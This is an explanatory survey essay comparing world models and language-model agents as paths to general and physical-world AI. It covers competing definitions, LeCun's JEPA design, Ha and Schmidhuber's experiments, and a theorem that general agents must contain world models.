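# World models and language-model agents as routes to general and physical-world AI

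## Background: how the two kinds of system work and what is in dispute

World models and language-model agents are two approaches to building AI systems that can act as well as answer questions. A world model, which can be learned or hand-built, predicts how an environment will change, usually given an agent's actions. A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, reading results, using tools such as a terminal or a browser, and selecting its next step. Researchers and laboratories disagree about which approach will lead to general AI and which will lead to AI that works well in the physical world.

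The disagreement is easiest to see by comparing two tasks, fixing a bug in a program and having a robot pick up a kind of cup it has never handled. Programmers now routinely give the first task to language-model agents, but the second is harder for these agents. Martin Hebert, a roboticist and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, remarks in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. The job involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the contact with the cup, and Hebert considers this much more complex than predicting the next word. His remark describes a chatbot with no body, so it doesn't address what a language model can do when connected to a robot. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers have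 begun to make such connections with general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude.

### Acting from a policy and planning with a model

Both tasks fit one mathematical scheme. The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. For the bug, that includes every file in the project, the installed libraries and whatever programs are running. For the cup, it includes position, weight, how slippery the glaze is and whether there is tea inside. An agent rarely has access to all of this. It receives an *observation*, such as the text of one file or the picture from one camera, and responds with an *action*, such as a terminal command or a movement of the gripper. The *transition function*, written p(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *reward* is a score for the result,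 based here on whether the tests pass or the cup leaves the table.

A *policy* is the rule or network that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Zhu writes it as a probability distribution over actions, given the task and all observations and actions so far. The history matters because one observation is seldom enough to choose the next action. The error message needed to diagnose a bug may have appeared ten commands ago, and a camera cannot show how heavy a cup is.

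An agent can act directly from its policy or plan first. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) calls these Mode-1 and Mode-2. In Mode-1, the system estimates the state from its observation, passes the estimate through the policy once, and acts. Mode-2 takes longer. For the cup, one component might propose a sequence of movements: reach from the left, close the gripper, lift. The world model predicts the state after each movement, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. A cost function scores each predicted state, with a high cost for a cup on its side, and the system adds up the scores. It then adjusts the movements to reduce the total until the plan is good enough, carries out only the first movement or two, observes again, and makes a new plan. Control engineers call this procedure *model-predictive control*. Observing again after each step limits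 the harm from a faulty model, because a new observation replaces the prediction before errors accumulate.

Planning is slow, so LeCun proposed training a policy to reproduce the actions that planning selected. A robot could then grasp cups without planning each movement. This complicates the dispute a little, because a fast policy may have learned its skill using a world model that no longer runs.

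One reason to use a world model is that it can be reused across tasks. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, points out that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward, ties everything the agent learns to one task. By contrast, the same model of how cups behave would serve for lifting a cup, pouring from it or stacking it, with only the goal changed. This advantage is not exclusive to world models, because a policy that takes the task as part of its input can also serve many tasks. Zhu's definition allows for such policies, and chatbots that follow instructions are a familiar example.

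The other reason is that mistakes are easier to undo when fixing a bug than when handling a cup. An agent fixing a bug hardly needs to predict what a change will do, because it can make the change, run the tests, read the result and undo the edit. The computer itself supplies the transition function, exactly and with little effort. This holds for a copy of the code, but not for deleting a customer database or sending an email. With the cup, every trial takes seconds of robot time, and somebody has to put the cup back or replace it if it breaks. Zhu lists the same obstacles for robots in general: real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, many situations cannot be reset, and accurate simulators are hard to build where objects touch. So the case for prediction is strongest where trials are slow, dangerous or hard to undo, and success at fixing bugs is weak evidence of how well an agent would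 handle a cup.

Three more terms describe the form a model takes. Oh calls a world model *explicit* if it has a transition model that a planner can query directly, by supplying a candidate action and getting back a predicted outcome. An *implicit* world model holds the same kind of knowledge inside a policy or some other trained network, where it influences behaviour but cannot be queried in this way. Many explicit models also use a *latent state*, a compressed internal description that replaces raw pixels or text. For example, a robot planning a grasp needs the cup's position and tilt but not the pattern on its side. Compression can also remove information the robot needs. In an extreme case described by Zhu, an encoder gives every situation the same description, which makes the next description perfectly predictable but means it contains no information the robot can use.

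### How developers make a language-model agent

In the first stage, pretraining, developers split a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. The product of the predicted probabilities is the probability the model assigns to the whole text. The training data include code, bug reports, error messages and programmers' arguments about what went wrong, so a model that predicts them well learns a good deal about how software fails. Developers then train the model on examples of good responses so that it follows instructions.

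Reinforcement learning comes next, and for software it relies on tasks with checkable answers. For example, a project may have a known bug and a set of tests that fail because of it. The model attempts many fixes, a program runs the tests on each, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the other steps less likely. Because the model doesn't need to be shown a correct fix, it can improve beyond the examples it started from. The quality of the tests limits this method, because if they miss something, training will reward a fix that passes them but leaves the bug in place. Whether a robot has lifted a cup can also be checked, but a computer can run thousands of software tests in the time a robot needs for a few lifts.

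Additional ordinary software makes the model an agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as a language model plus a *harness*, the code that assembles the model's input, interprets its output, calls the tools and keeps track of progress. To fix the bug, the harness passes the model a description of the fault. The model writes some reasoning and a command to search the project. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes another command, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the budget runs out.

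In the vocabulary above, the language model is the policy and the growing text is the history. The model may also contain an implicit world model. A record of such a session alternates between commands and their results, and Zhu observes that a model trained to predict the next token in these records learns a policy by predicting the commands and learns how the environment responds by predicting the results. He cautions that a network can produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what an unfamiliar action will do, or what will have happened many steps later.

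### How a robot learns from demonstrations

Most robot policies start from imitation. A person steers a robot arm by remote control through hundreds or thousands of grasps while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then adjusts the policy to make the person's recorded action as probable as possible in each recorded situation, a method called *behaviour cloning*. Zhu gives an example in which the policy outputs only seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the gripper and one to open or close it. Developers often begin with a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so that the robot can respond to "the blue cup" without a demonstration for every blue cup. The result is a *vision-language-action model*. Imitation has two well-known weaknesses. A small error can bring the gripper to a position that no demonstrator ever visited,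 where the next action is likely to be worse, so errors can compound. And a policy that only copies people cannot become better than they are.

### From Craik to LeCun

The idea that thinking relies on an internal model is older than AI. Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and so can try out alternatives before committing to one. In his example, an engineer who can predict whether a bridge design will bear a train does not have to build a series of bridges and send a train over each. Craik also compared thought to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations in the same way. He held that the only logical difference between a model and the real thing is that the model is cheaper, faster and more convenient. Hebert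 makes a similar point about robots today.

Control engineers applied the principle from the 1950s onwards with equations they wrote by hand, and learned versions came later. Schmidhuber's *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback* (1990) described two neural networks, one that controlled the agent and one that predicted the controller's next inputs, including "pain" inputs whose desired value was always zero. The algorithm sent the predicted pain backwards through the model network to work out which changes to the controller would reduce it. Schmidhuber warned that if the two networks were trained together, the controller might settle into repeating one action, and the model would then never learn what the alternatives did. The phrase "world model" was already in use that year, in Thrun, Möller and Linden's *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), which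 included a robotics application and a pole-balancing task.

In 2018, twenty-eight years after Schmidhuber's paper, Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* made the approach work on raw images. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits it with the first system to do so at scale. Their agent had three parts. A vision network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers. A memory network used that list and the agent's action to predict a range of possible next lists. A small controller chose the actions, using about a thousand adjustable parameters compared with several million in the other two parts.

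Ha and Schmidhuber ran two experiments that support different claims. In the first, a controller learned to play a car-racing game in the real game, using the predictive memory network's internal state as an extra input. It averaged 906 points with that input and 632 without it; 900 counts as solving the task. The memory network gave the controller better information but was not used for planning. The second experiment used a scene from the game *Doom* in which the player must dodge fireballs. The controller trained entirely inside the memory network's simulation, which the researchers had built from 10,000 rounds of random play. It then survived for an average of about 1,100 time steps in the real game, above the 750 the task required.

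The result depended heavily on the amount of randomness in the simulated game. With very little randomness, the simulated monsters never fired, and the controller scored 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 in the simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly below the 210 that random play achieves. In other early runs, it found ways of moving that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which is impossible in the real game. More randomness made these flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the game impossible to learn. The researchers compared settings by testing the controllers in the real game. An agent that trains inside a model will exploit the model's errors if it can, so a high score in simulation may be a result of those errors.

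LeCun's 2022 paper, written while he was at Meta, proposed a complete design centred on a world model, with modules for perception, memory, cost and action, and another that configures the rest for the task at hand. He said that almost none of the parts were original. His contribution was to combine them and to propose a method, the *joint embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), for training the world model to predict latent states instead of pixels. He wrote that designing and training world models was arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades.

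### Four questions in one dispute

People who argue about world models define the term differently, and they are often answering different questions as well. One question is whether an agent needs a world model or merely does better with one. LeCun leans towards need and suggests that common sense itself may be a collection of world models. Hebert makes the milder claim that they offer a faster and cheaper path to capable robots, which is far easier to support. For example, a world model that halves the time a robot takes to learn to lift cups is clearly useful. A robot that learned to lift them without a world model would refute LeCun only if nothing inside its policy was doing the same job.

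Researchers disagree about whether the world model must be explicit. LeCun's design makes it a separate module. Zhu holds that one network can learn both to predict and to act, and regards language-model agents, refined by interaction, as a promising path to generalist systems. So even a proof that every capable agent must contain predictive knowledge would not show that laboratories need to build a separate predictor.

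The two camps also differ in the kind of task they emphasize. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, argues from the physical side that language models learn the statistics of text, while world models learn those of space and time. OpenAI and Anthropic represent the digital side, more through their main products, which are language models and the agents built on them, than through any stated position. The camps overlap, however. Louis Castricato left a doctorate on language models, convinced that only applications remained in that field, and founded Overworld. ABC News reports that the company is using world models to build video games, which are digital products.

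Finally, some claims concern what is possible, and others concern what is quickest. Someone may think that a language model could learn to control a hand but expect it to take too long. Another person may think that it never could, yet build language models first because software agents are useful now. The two kinds of claim also need different evidence. A few clear successes would refute the claim that a language model cannot pick up an unfamiliar cup. Testing whether world models are the quicker way to build a robot that can do so would require comparing the time and money each route takes, over a great many cups.

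## What counts as a world model

Researchers in computer vision, robotics and reinforcement learning all say they are building world models, but they mean quite different systems. A claim such as "robots need world models" can therefore be true, false or trivial, depending on the definition. The definition now also matters somewhat in practice, because preparatory work on a Chinese national standard for world models has begun, according to *世界模型* ("World Models") in Science and Technology Daily (2026).

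### The competing definitions

In slides for an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that predicts the outcome of an intervention on a system, given an observation of that system. The interventions he cares about most are an agent's own actions. Brown University (2026) quotes his complaint that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict what their actions will lead to. His definition also requires the model to predict in an abstract representation that leaves out most of the detail. For a cup pushed off a table, it would predict that the cup falls and breaks, but not the shape of each shard. According to the slides, world models should not be simulators, digital twins, generative models or video generators.

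Only the first half works as a definition. The second half describes how LeCun would build a world model. If it were a requirement, Ha and Schmidhuber's system, which made the term popular, might not qualify, because its vision network learned by reconstructing video frames and is therefore a generative model.

Fei-Fei Li and her company take another approach. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from the loop of action, state and observation, and sorts world models by the part of the loop they output:

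- *Renderers* output observations, as pixels meant for human eyes.
- *Simulators* output state, meaning geometry and physical properties that a program can compute with.
- *Planners* take an observation and a goal, and output actions.

A renderer would show the cup from a new angle, a simulator would give its position after a push, and a planner would move the hand. World Labs sees all three as expressions of the same underlying understanding and expects them to merge. Its product Marble already outputs both a scene for viewing and solid shapes that a physics engine can use.

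Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) objects that this taxonomy classifies outputs without defining the model itself, since one internal representation could produce pixels, physical states or actions depending on the query. The objection is fair, but the paper's own definition is too narrow. It defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources, which arbitrarily excludes software and board games.

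The broadest definition, from Zhu in October 2026, includes any learned representation that captures something of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. This would seem to include a network that only detects whether a photograph contains a cup. Zhu made the definition broad to cover how people use the term, but spends most of the paper on the narrower class of models that predict change.

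*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning specialists often use "world model" narrowly, to mean a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for learned or partly learned models that can predict the effects of interventions, and it keeps the policy outside the world model. It also proposes three tests for whether a model is fit to plan with. The model's predictions must stay usable over many steps, a changed action must change the prediction in the right direction, and the predicted futures must obey the rules of the domain. The paper calls a model that passes these tests a "simulator", but World Labs uses that word differently.

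Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, finds the excitement odd. "AI has been using world models since the 1950s," he told Brodsky in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, adding that the idea is about as new as suggesting that mathematics might help physics. Russell must be counting models that people wrote by hand. *Business World Model* (2026) describes the early planning programs as relying on hand-crafted models in symbolic logic. Zhu's definition, which includes the word "learned", would exclude those models. Russell's usage seems better here, because a planner can use a model to predict what its actions will do whether people wrote the model or a machine learned it. Learning changes how many situations a model can cover, and the recent progress has been in that coverage.

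### Five hard cases

The table applies four of the definitions literally to some awkward examples. It uses only the first half of LeCun's definition.

| Case | LeCun | World Labs | Zhu | Chu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator that takes no actions | No | Yes, a renderer | Yes | A one-step predictor at most |
| Hand-written physics engine | Yes, though not the kind he recommends | Yes, a simulator | No, because nobody trained it | No, unless part of it is learned |
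| Chess program with coded rules | Yes | A simulator and a planner | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Robot policy that never simulates | No | Yes, a planner | Only implicitly | No |
| Language model asked what a shell command will print | Yes, though not the kind he recommends | Closest to a renderer | Yes | Yes |

The video generator shows why actions matter. A model that continues a clip without knowing the action has learned an average:

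p(next frame | frames so far) = Σ p(action | frames so far) × p(next frame | frames so far, action), summed over all actions.

Suppose that in the training videos, nine in ten hands that reach for a cup lift it and the rest knock it over. The generator will correctly assign lifting a probability of 0.9. But a robot needs to know which movements knock cups over, and that probability averages over all the movements. Zhu therefore regards such models as useful prior knowledge but of limited use for planning.

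A text prompt complicates this case, because "a hand pushes the cup" describes an action. Chu and colleagues' second test handles this well by changing "pushes" to "lifts" and checking whether the cup moves as it should. Some researchers still include video in the definition. According to *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), the chipmaker Nvidia holds that world models learn an environment's dynamics and generate videos of it, which is close to what LeCun says world models should not be.

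A physics engine takes positions, masses and a push, and computes where everything goes. People disagree about whether it counts as a world model because its equations are written by hand and because it simulates in such detail. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes, says he uses the term for something close to a physics engine, which keeps a record of particular entities and their properties. LeCun traces world models in his slides back to the hand-written equations of optimal control in 1962, so he probably objects to simulators because of their detail, not because people wrote them by hand.

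A chess program's rules determine the exact position after any legal move, and the program searches through those positions before it plays. The rules don't determine which legal reply the opponent will choose, so the program has to assume one, usually a strong one. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, reached superhuman level without access to the rules. It learned a model that, as Zidan and colleagues describe it, predicts only the quantities that planning needs. Both programs look ahead with a model, but a definition of "world model" that requires learning would include only MuZero's. That distinction reflects how each program got its model more than how it chooses a move.

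The definitions conflict most over the robot policy. World Labs classes vision-language-action models as planners, and so as world models. In his slides, LeCun calls the same arrangement "System 1", the counterpart of Mode-1 in his 2022 paper, and contrasts it with systems that use a world model. If every controller that outputs actions is a world model, as World Labs' usage implies, then every robot that moves already has one, and the claim that robots need them is trivial. It is clearer to exclude the policy and call any predictive knowledge inside it an implicit world model, which researchers then have to show exists.

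An example of the last case is a language model predicting what `rm a.txt && ls` will print in a folder that holds two files, a.txt and b.txt. The right answer is "b.txt", since the command deletes the first file and lists what is left. The folder's contents are the observation, the command is the intervention and the printed text is the outcome, so the language model is doing what the first half of LeCun's definition requires. If the folder is read-only, the deletion fails, `ls` never runs and the screen shows an error message. Chu and colleagues remark that digital environments are largely deterministic but branch heavily through permission checks and error codes of this kind. Predictions about these environments are also easy to check, because anyone can run the command and compare the output. If the harness prompts the same network for the next command instead of the output, the network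 serves as a policy.

### Is a language model a special case of a world model?

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues for something stronger, that every language model already is a world model of a restricted kind. He defines a world model as a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T, and a distribution over starting states. For a language model whose vocabulary is V, he fills these in as follows:

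- S = V*, the set of all finite sequences of tokens.
- A = V, because the only action is to choose the next token.
- T(s, a) puts all its probability on s·a, the old sequence with the new token appended.
- The language model supplies the policy, a probability for each possible next token given the sequence so far.

From the state "The cup fell off the", the action "table" always leads to "The cup fell off the table". World models can also have continuous states and act on an outside environment, so language models are a proper subset of world models. *From r to Q* (2024) uses the same states, actions and transitions for language models to analyse how developers train them on human preferences, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) uses them for reinforcement learning.

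The containment holds but proves very little, because training a language model adjusts the policy, which is not among the four items in Dubois's definition. Those items are the same for any two models that share a vocabulary, even if one has random weights. A typewriter with no correction key also fits the scheme, with the page as the state and each keystroke as an action. The language model's transition function predicts what the text will look like after one more token, and it contains no information about physical objects such as cups.

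Dubois recognizes part of the problem, granting that the transition is trivial and that all the content is in the policy. He describes the language model as both agent and simulator. But in doing so, he concedes most of LeCun's claim that a language-model agent is a policy with no world model to consult.

A more interesting reduction groups the tokens. Let h be the record of a terminal session so far, a the next command, and o its output, consisting of tokens x₁ to xₙ. Multiplying the language model's next-token probabilities gives

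p(o | h, a) = p(x₁ | h, a) × p(x₂ | h, a, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | h, a, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

This is an action-conditioned model in Zhu's sense, and training has shaped every factor in it, which makes a language model a world model of the terminal in a way that a typewriter is not. Its quality as a world model depends on how accurate the probabilities are, which only experiments can show. Dubois also cites experiments that found board positions encoded inside networks trained on game moves, but that evidence would be just as strong without the reduction.

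His second claim is that a continuous path runs from next-token prediction to LeCun's JEPA. He lists five restrictions on language models: their states are token sequences, they act one token at a time, they recompute the state from the text at every pass, they train on raw text, and they use the transformer, a network design suited to discrete tokens. He argues that current research is relaxing these one by one. Multi-token prediction adds output heads so that the network predicts several upcoming tokens at once, which Dubois credits with a 15% improvement on a programming benchmark. Future-summary prediction trains an extra head on a compressed description of the upcoming text, such as the set of words in it. In next-latent prediction, the transformer predicts its own next internal state. The path ends with JEPA, in which the model predicts the latent state of a future observation given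 an action in an outside environment.

Every station before JEPA can train on internet text, which Dubois puts at about 10¹³ tokens. For the last station, he estimates about 10⁹ samples, each consisting of an observation, an action and the observation that followed. He calls this ten-thousandfold drop the real data cliff.

The cliff is real, but he puts it in slightly the wrong place. The final step both replaces text with sensor data and adds outside actions, and either change can be made without the other. Terminal records already contain actions and their results, entirely in text. Sensor data can also be used without recorded actions. According to LeCun's slides, V-JEPA 2, a JEPA model for video, was trained on a million hours of unlabelled video. So recorded actions, particularly physical ones, are scarce, while latent prediction itself can use plentiful data. A laboratory seems able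 to move in several directions rather than along a single path.

None of this shows which system would be better at lifting cups. Straight lines are a special case of polynomials, yet a straight line will often predict new points better than a tenth-degree curve fitted to the same dozen measurements. Belonging to the wider class doesn't make a model better, nor does it mean that a laboratory can train it with the data it has or run it fast enough to control a robot hand. Models restricted to tokens can also control robots. Zhu points out that RT-2 and OpenVLA, two vision-language-action models, represent movements as discrete tokens and predict them much as a language model predicts words. Dubois accepts that current language models can't plan with action-conditioned latent models. He expects to reach that ability gradually, but he offers no robot experiment to show that the gradual route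 is better.

### Four contrasts under one name

The contrast between world models and language models combines four independent distinctions: what data the system was trained on, what it predicts, whether it uses predictions to make decisions, and whether the predictor is a separate component.

Training data is a poor guide to how world models and language-model agents otherwise differ, although their names suggest that one learns from video or robot recordings and the other from text. A world model that predicts terminal output may have learned from text alone, and vision-language-action models use both kinds of data.

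A model may predict tokens, pixels, latent states or actions, and the type of data it learns from does not determine which. Next-latent prediction, for example, works on text. Video generators and V-JEPA both learn from video, so LeCun's objection to the generators is entirely about what they predict. Shanghai AI Laboratory agrees with him that perfect pixels should not be the goal, but it values reconstruction for showing what a compressed representation has lost, and wants experiments to determine how much it matters.

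Systems also differ in whether they predict the future before acting. A world action model is a robot policy, usually built on a video model, that predicts future observations and actions together. *Fast-WAM* (2026) kept video prediction during training but skipped it when the robot acted. It performed nearly as well as versions that predicted the future first, whereas removing video prediction from training reduced performance much more. *iWAM* (2026) disputes how far this result extends. It found that policies that generated a future before acting generalized better in unfamiliar settings, and that Fast-WAM lost this advantage. On either account, a robot may benefit from learning to predict during training even if it doesn't generate predictions before it acts.

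LeCun's design makes the predictor a separate module. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 uses one shared network that can generate video, predict the effects of actions or choose actions, depending on how its users configure it. A harness can also consult predictions without a separate component, by calling the same language model once to propose a command and again to predict its output. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Doom* agent had a separate predictive network but did not use it to look ahead during the real game. A language-model agent and a JEPA planner would differ in all four ways, so a contest between them on the same robot would not show which difference was responsible for the result.

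## Whether a general agent must contain a world model, and whether language models do

Some researchers have tried to prove that every sufficiently capable agent must have an implicit world model. Others have trained networks on small worlds with known rules, such as board games and planetary orbits, and then tested what the networks learned.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that an agent that keeps sensing and reacting can do without a world model, because the world is its own best model. An influential theorem by Conant and Ashby (1970) concludes that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, which would contradict Brooks if "model" had its usual meaning. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that a good regulator follows a fixed rule,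 and even a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation would count as a "model". They set out to prove that general agents need a model in a stronger sense.

### The setting and the regret condition

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, where any state can be reached from any other through some sequence of actions. The agent sees the whole state, receives a goal as part of its input, and always responds to the same history and goal with the same action. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent works internally or how it was trained.

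In the simplest goals, the agent must bring about a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these in a fixed order, and the number combined is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is difficult, the robot does better to look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence of how difficult the repair is.

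The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

The number δ is the largest fraction by which an agent's success rate may fall short of the best possible agent's. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. This regret condition describes only competence, so an agent that satisfies it could be a planner, a neural network or a very large lookup table.

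### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Suppose a robot can push a cup, and each push tips the cup over with probability p. The robot can always stand the cup up again. An observer wants to learn p without ever seeing the cup, and offers the robot a choice between two goals:

- Press the left button, then push the cup ten times and tip it over *at most* k times.
- Press the right button, then push the cup ten times and tip it over *more than* k times.

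The robot can't influence how many pushes tip the cup, so it can only choose the more likely goal. The number of tips follows a binomial distribution. If p is 0.2, the chance of at most one tip in ten pushes is 0.38, so with k = 1 a perfect robot presses the right-hand button. The chance of at most two tips is 0.68, so with k = 2 it presses the left-hand one. The observer raises k from zero, sees the robot switch at k = 2, and divides 2 by the ten pushes to get 0.2, which is p.

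An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong k, but it can choose the less likely goal only if that goal's probability is at least 1 − δ times the other's. With δ = 0.1, neither choice above is close enough to allow a mistake, so the robot still switches at k = 2. With δ = 0.5, it may switch at k = 1, and the observer would then estimate p as 0.1.

Repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function. Richens and colleagues prove that each estimate p̂ satisfies

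|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When δ is small and n is large, they show that the error shrinks faster, in proportion to δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, with one link for the button and two for each push. For p = 0.2, the general bound comes to:

| Pushes | Goal depth n | Maximum error if δ = 0.1 | Maximum error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
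| 100 | 201 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.013 | 0.04 |

At depth 21, a fairly good robot reveals only that p is between 0.07 and 0.33. At depth 2,001, it reveals p to within about 0.01. The bottom right entry is surprising because the robot there achieves as little as a tenth of the best possible success rate, yet still reveals p to within 0.04. This happens because a thousand pushes almost always produce close to 200 tips. Any k much below or above 200 therefore makes one of the two goals nearly impossible, and even a poor robot has to avoid such goals.

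The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a push cracks the cup one time in a thousand, the maximum error at depth 2,001 with δ = 0.1 is slightly more than 0.001, as large as the probability itself. A robot could treat cracking as impossible and still satisfy the regret condition. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their agents need only learn the more common transitions, which is a concern where rare accidents matter.

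### Why short-sighted agents escape

Agents that pursue only immediate goals don't need a world model in this sense. A robot asked to tip a cup in its next step only needs to know which action is most likely to work. If it pushes the cup instead of tapping it, an observer learns that pushing is at least as likely to work as tapping, but not how likely either is. The robot would make the same choice whether the probabilities for pushing and tapping were 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.9 and 0.8.

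Richens and colleagues turn this into a second theorem. They consider an environment where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal for any immediate goal, whatever the probabilities, so an observer can't use an agent's choices to narrow down any of them. Goals with many steps make this possible because repeated attempts turn a probability into a count, which the observer can compare with a known threshold.

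Pretraining alone doesn't guarantee that a language model can achieve goals of any depth, because predicting the next token well is a different skill from the one the regret condition requires. Reinforcement learning on long software tasks brings a model closer to meeting that condition, since a successful fix often depends on running dozens of commands in the right order.

### How far the result reaches

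The theorem assumes that every state can lead to every other, which excludes some of the cases in which prediction is most valuable. A robot that knocks over a cup can stand it up again, but if the cup shatters, the robot can't return to the earlier state for another attempt, and the proof relies on those returns. So the theorem doesn't cover irreversible actions such as breaking a cup, deleting a database or sending an email.

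The robot also has to press a button before its first push. If it could push the cup fifty times, count the tips and then choose, it would need no prior knowledge of p. A language-model agent fixing a bug can often make repeated attempts like this. Richens and colleagues similarly remark that a creature that had to solve such tasks without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure meant death, would have to learn a world model. Brooks's advice to use the world itself as the model seems sound where attempts are quick and failure does little harm, and the theorem does not contradict it there.

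*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other assumptions, one of which is that the agent never randomizes. Without that assumption, the result still holds, with a larger error, as long as δ is below one half. An agent with δ = 0.5 could make every choice between two buttons by tossing a coin and still meet the condition, and its choices would then reveal nothing.

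The other assumption is full observation. Cifuentes extends the result by proving that even an agent that sees nothing useful must know the transition probabilities. The goals have no deadline, so a robot with a covered camera could press a button, then act at random, and eventually complete its ten pushes. The only skill it would need is choosing the right button. But it would never find out whether it had succeeded, because the proof defines goals by what actually happened to the cup. If the goals concerned only what the camera shows, a robot whose camera always showed the same image could be perfect without knowing anything about cups. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

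This difference matters in practice for real robots. Owners want a cup to actually be upright, but developers can reward only what their sensors detect. An agent trained on such rewards is closer to the case where the theorem fails.

Cifuentes also requires less generality from the agent. In the original proof, "at most k tips" covers every order in which the tips could occur, and the number of such goals grows extremely fast with depth. His version needs only bets between two fixed sequences. For example, the robot might choose between betting that a single push tips the cup and betting that m pushes in a row leave it upright. With p = 0.2, a perfect robot bets on the upright cup when m is 7 (probability 0.21) and on the tip when m is 8, because the probability of the cup staying upright is then only 0.17. Only values of p between about 0.19 and 0.20 fit both answers, although no goal here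 is deeper than 17. With deterministic agents and δ below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

### Present, but in what sense

The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A printed list of the robot's answers to every bet would contain p in the same sense, even though a list can't simulate a cup falling over.

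The theorem also does not imply an explicit world model. To find out from a policy what a push will do, someone has to give it a series of carefully designed goals for each transition, then use a separate program to plan with the results. A laboratory using the hidden model this way would still have to build most of LeCun's design around it.

The paper's experiment has a related limitation, which is that its agents planned with a learned world model from the start. Richens and colleagues generated random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, let agents learn from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and then tried to recover the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. The recovery worked even though every agent failed some goals completely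 and so did not meet the regret condition. This suggests that the result holds for agents that are competent on average, which is the most that could be expected of any real agent. The experiment shows that the method can extract a world model an agent already has, but it does not test whether agents trained without one develop one.

### How both camps can cite the theorem

Supporters of world models can cite the paper's own conclusions. Richens and colleagues write that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, that their result removes a main reason for avoiding world models, and that it favours designs such as LeCun's, which explicitly tackle the problem of learning a model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models.

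People who build language-model agents can use the same theorem to argue that they needn't do anything differently, because it applies to any agent that is competent enough, however its developers made it. If training a language model on more and longer tasks keeps making it more competent, its implicit world model must also be improving, and a separate module would duplicate it. Richens and colleagues also support this reading, suggesting that agents acquire implicit world models because doing well on many training tasks requires it, and that this could explain why large models have abilities that nobody trained them for.

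Both arguments use the theorem correctly. Under the theorem, an agent must contain a world model if it is general, and each camp adds its own premise. LeCun holds that today's agents cannot predict the effects of their actions, which would mean that they aren't general and won't become so until they can. His opponents hold that the agents are already fairly general, or soon will be, which would mean that they can predict these effects, or soon will. The two camps disagree about what the agents can do, and the theorem cannot settle that. It also doesn't show that training a large policy is the best way to acquire the knowledge. A separate module may still be more efficient, even if a large enough policy would learn it eventually.

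The result from Richens and colleagues makes it hard to argue that an agent could handle long tasks of every kind while knowing nothing about how its environment works. They note that training an agent to handle such tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment, so leaving out a separate world-model module does not avoid the difficulty.

### Three findings that are easy to confuse

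Experiments on trained networks can show three different things. Suppose a network predicts what each command in a terminal session will print, based on the session's record. Researchers may be able to *decode* the current folder from the network's internal activity. They may also find that the network *uses* this information, so that changing it changes the prediction. Finally, they may find that the predictions *stay correct under changed conditions*, such as when someone renames the folder halfway through the session. Each finding can hold without the next, but reports of "world models inside language models" have often relied on decoding alone.

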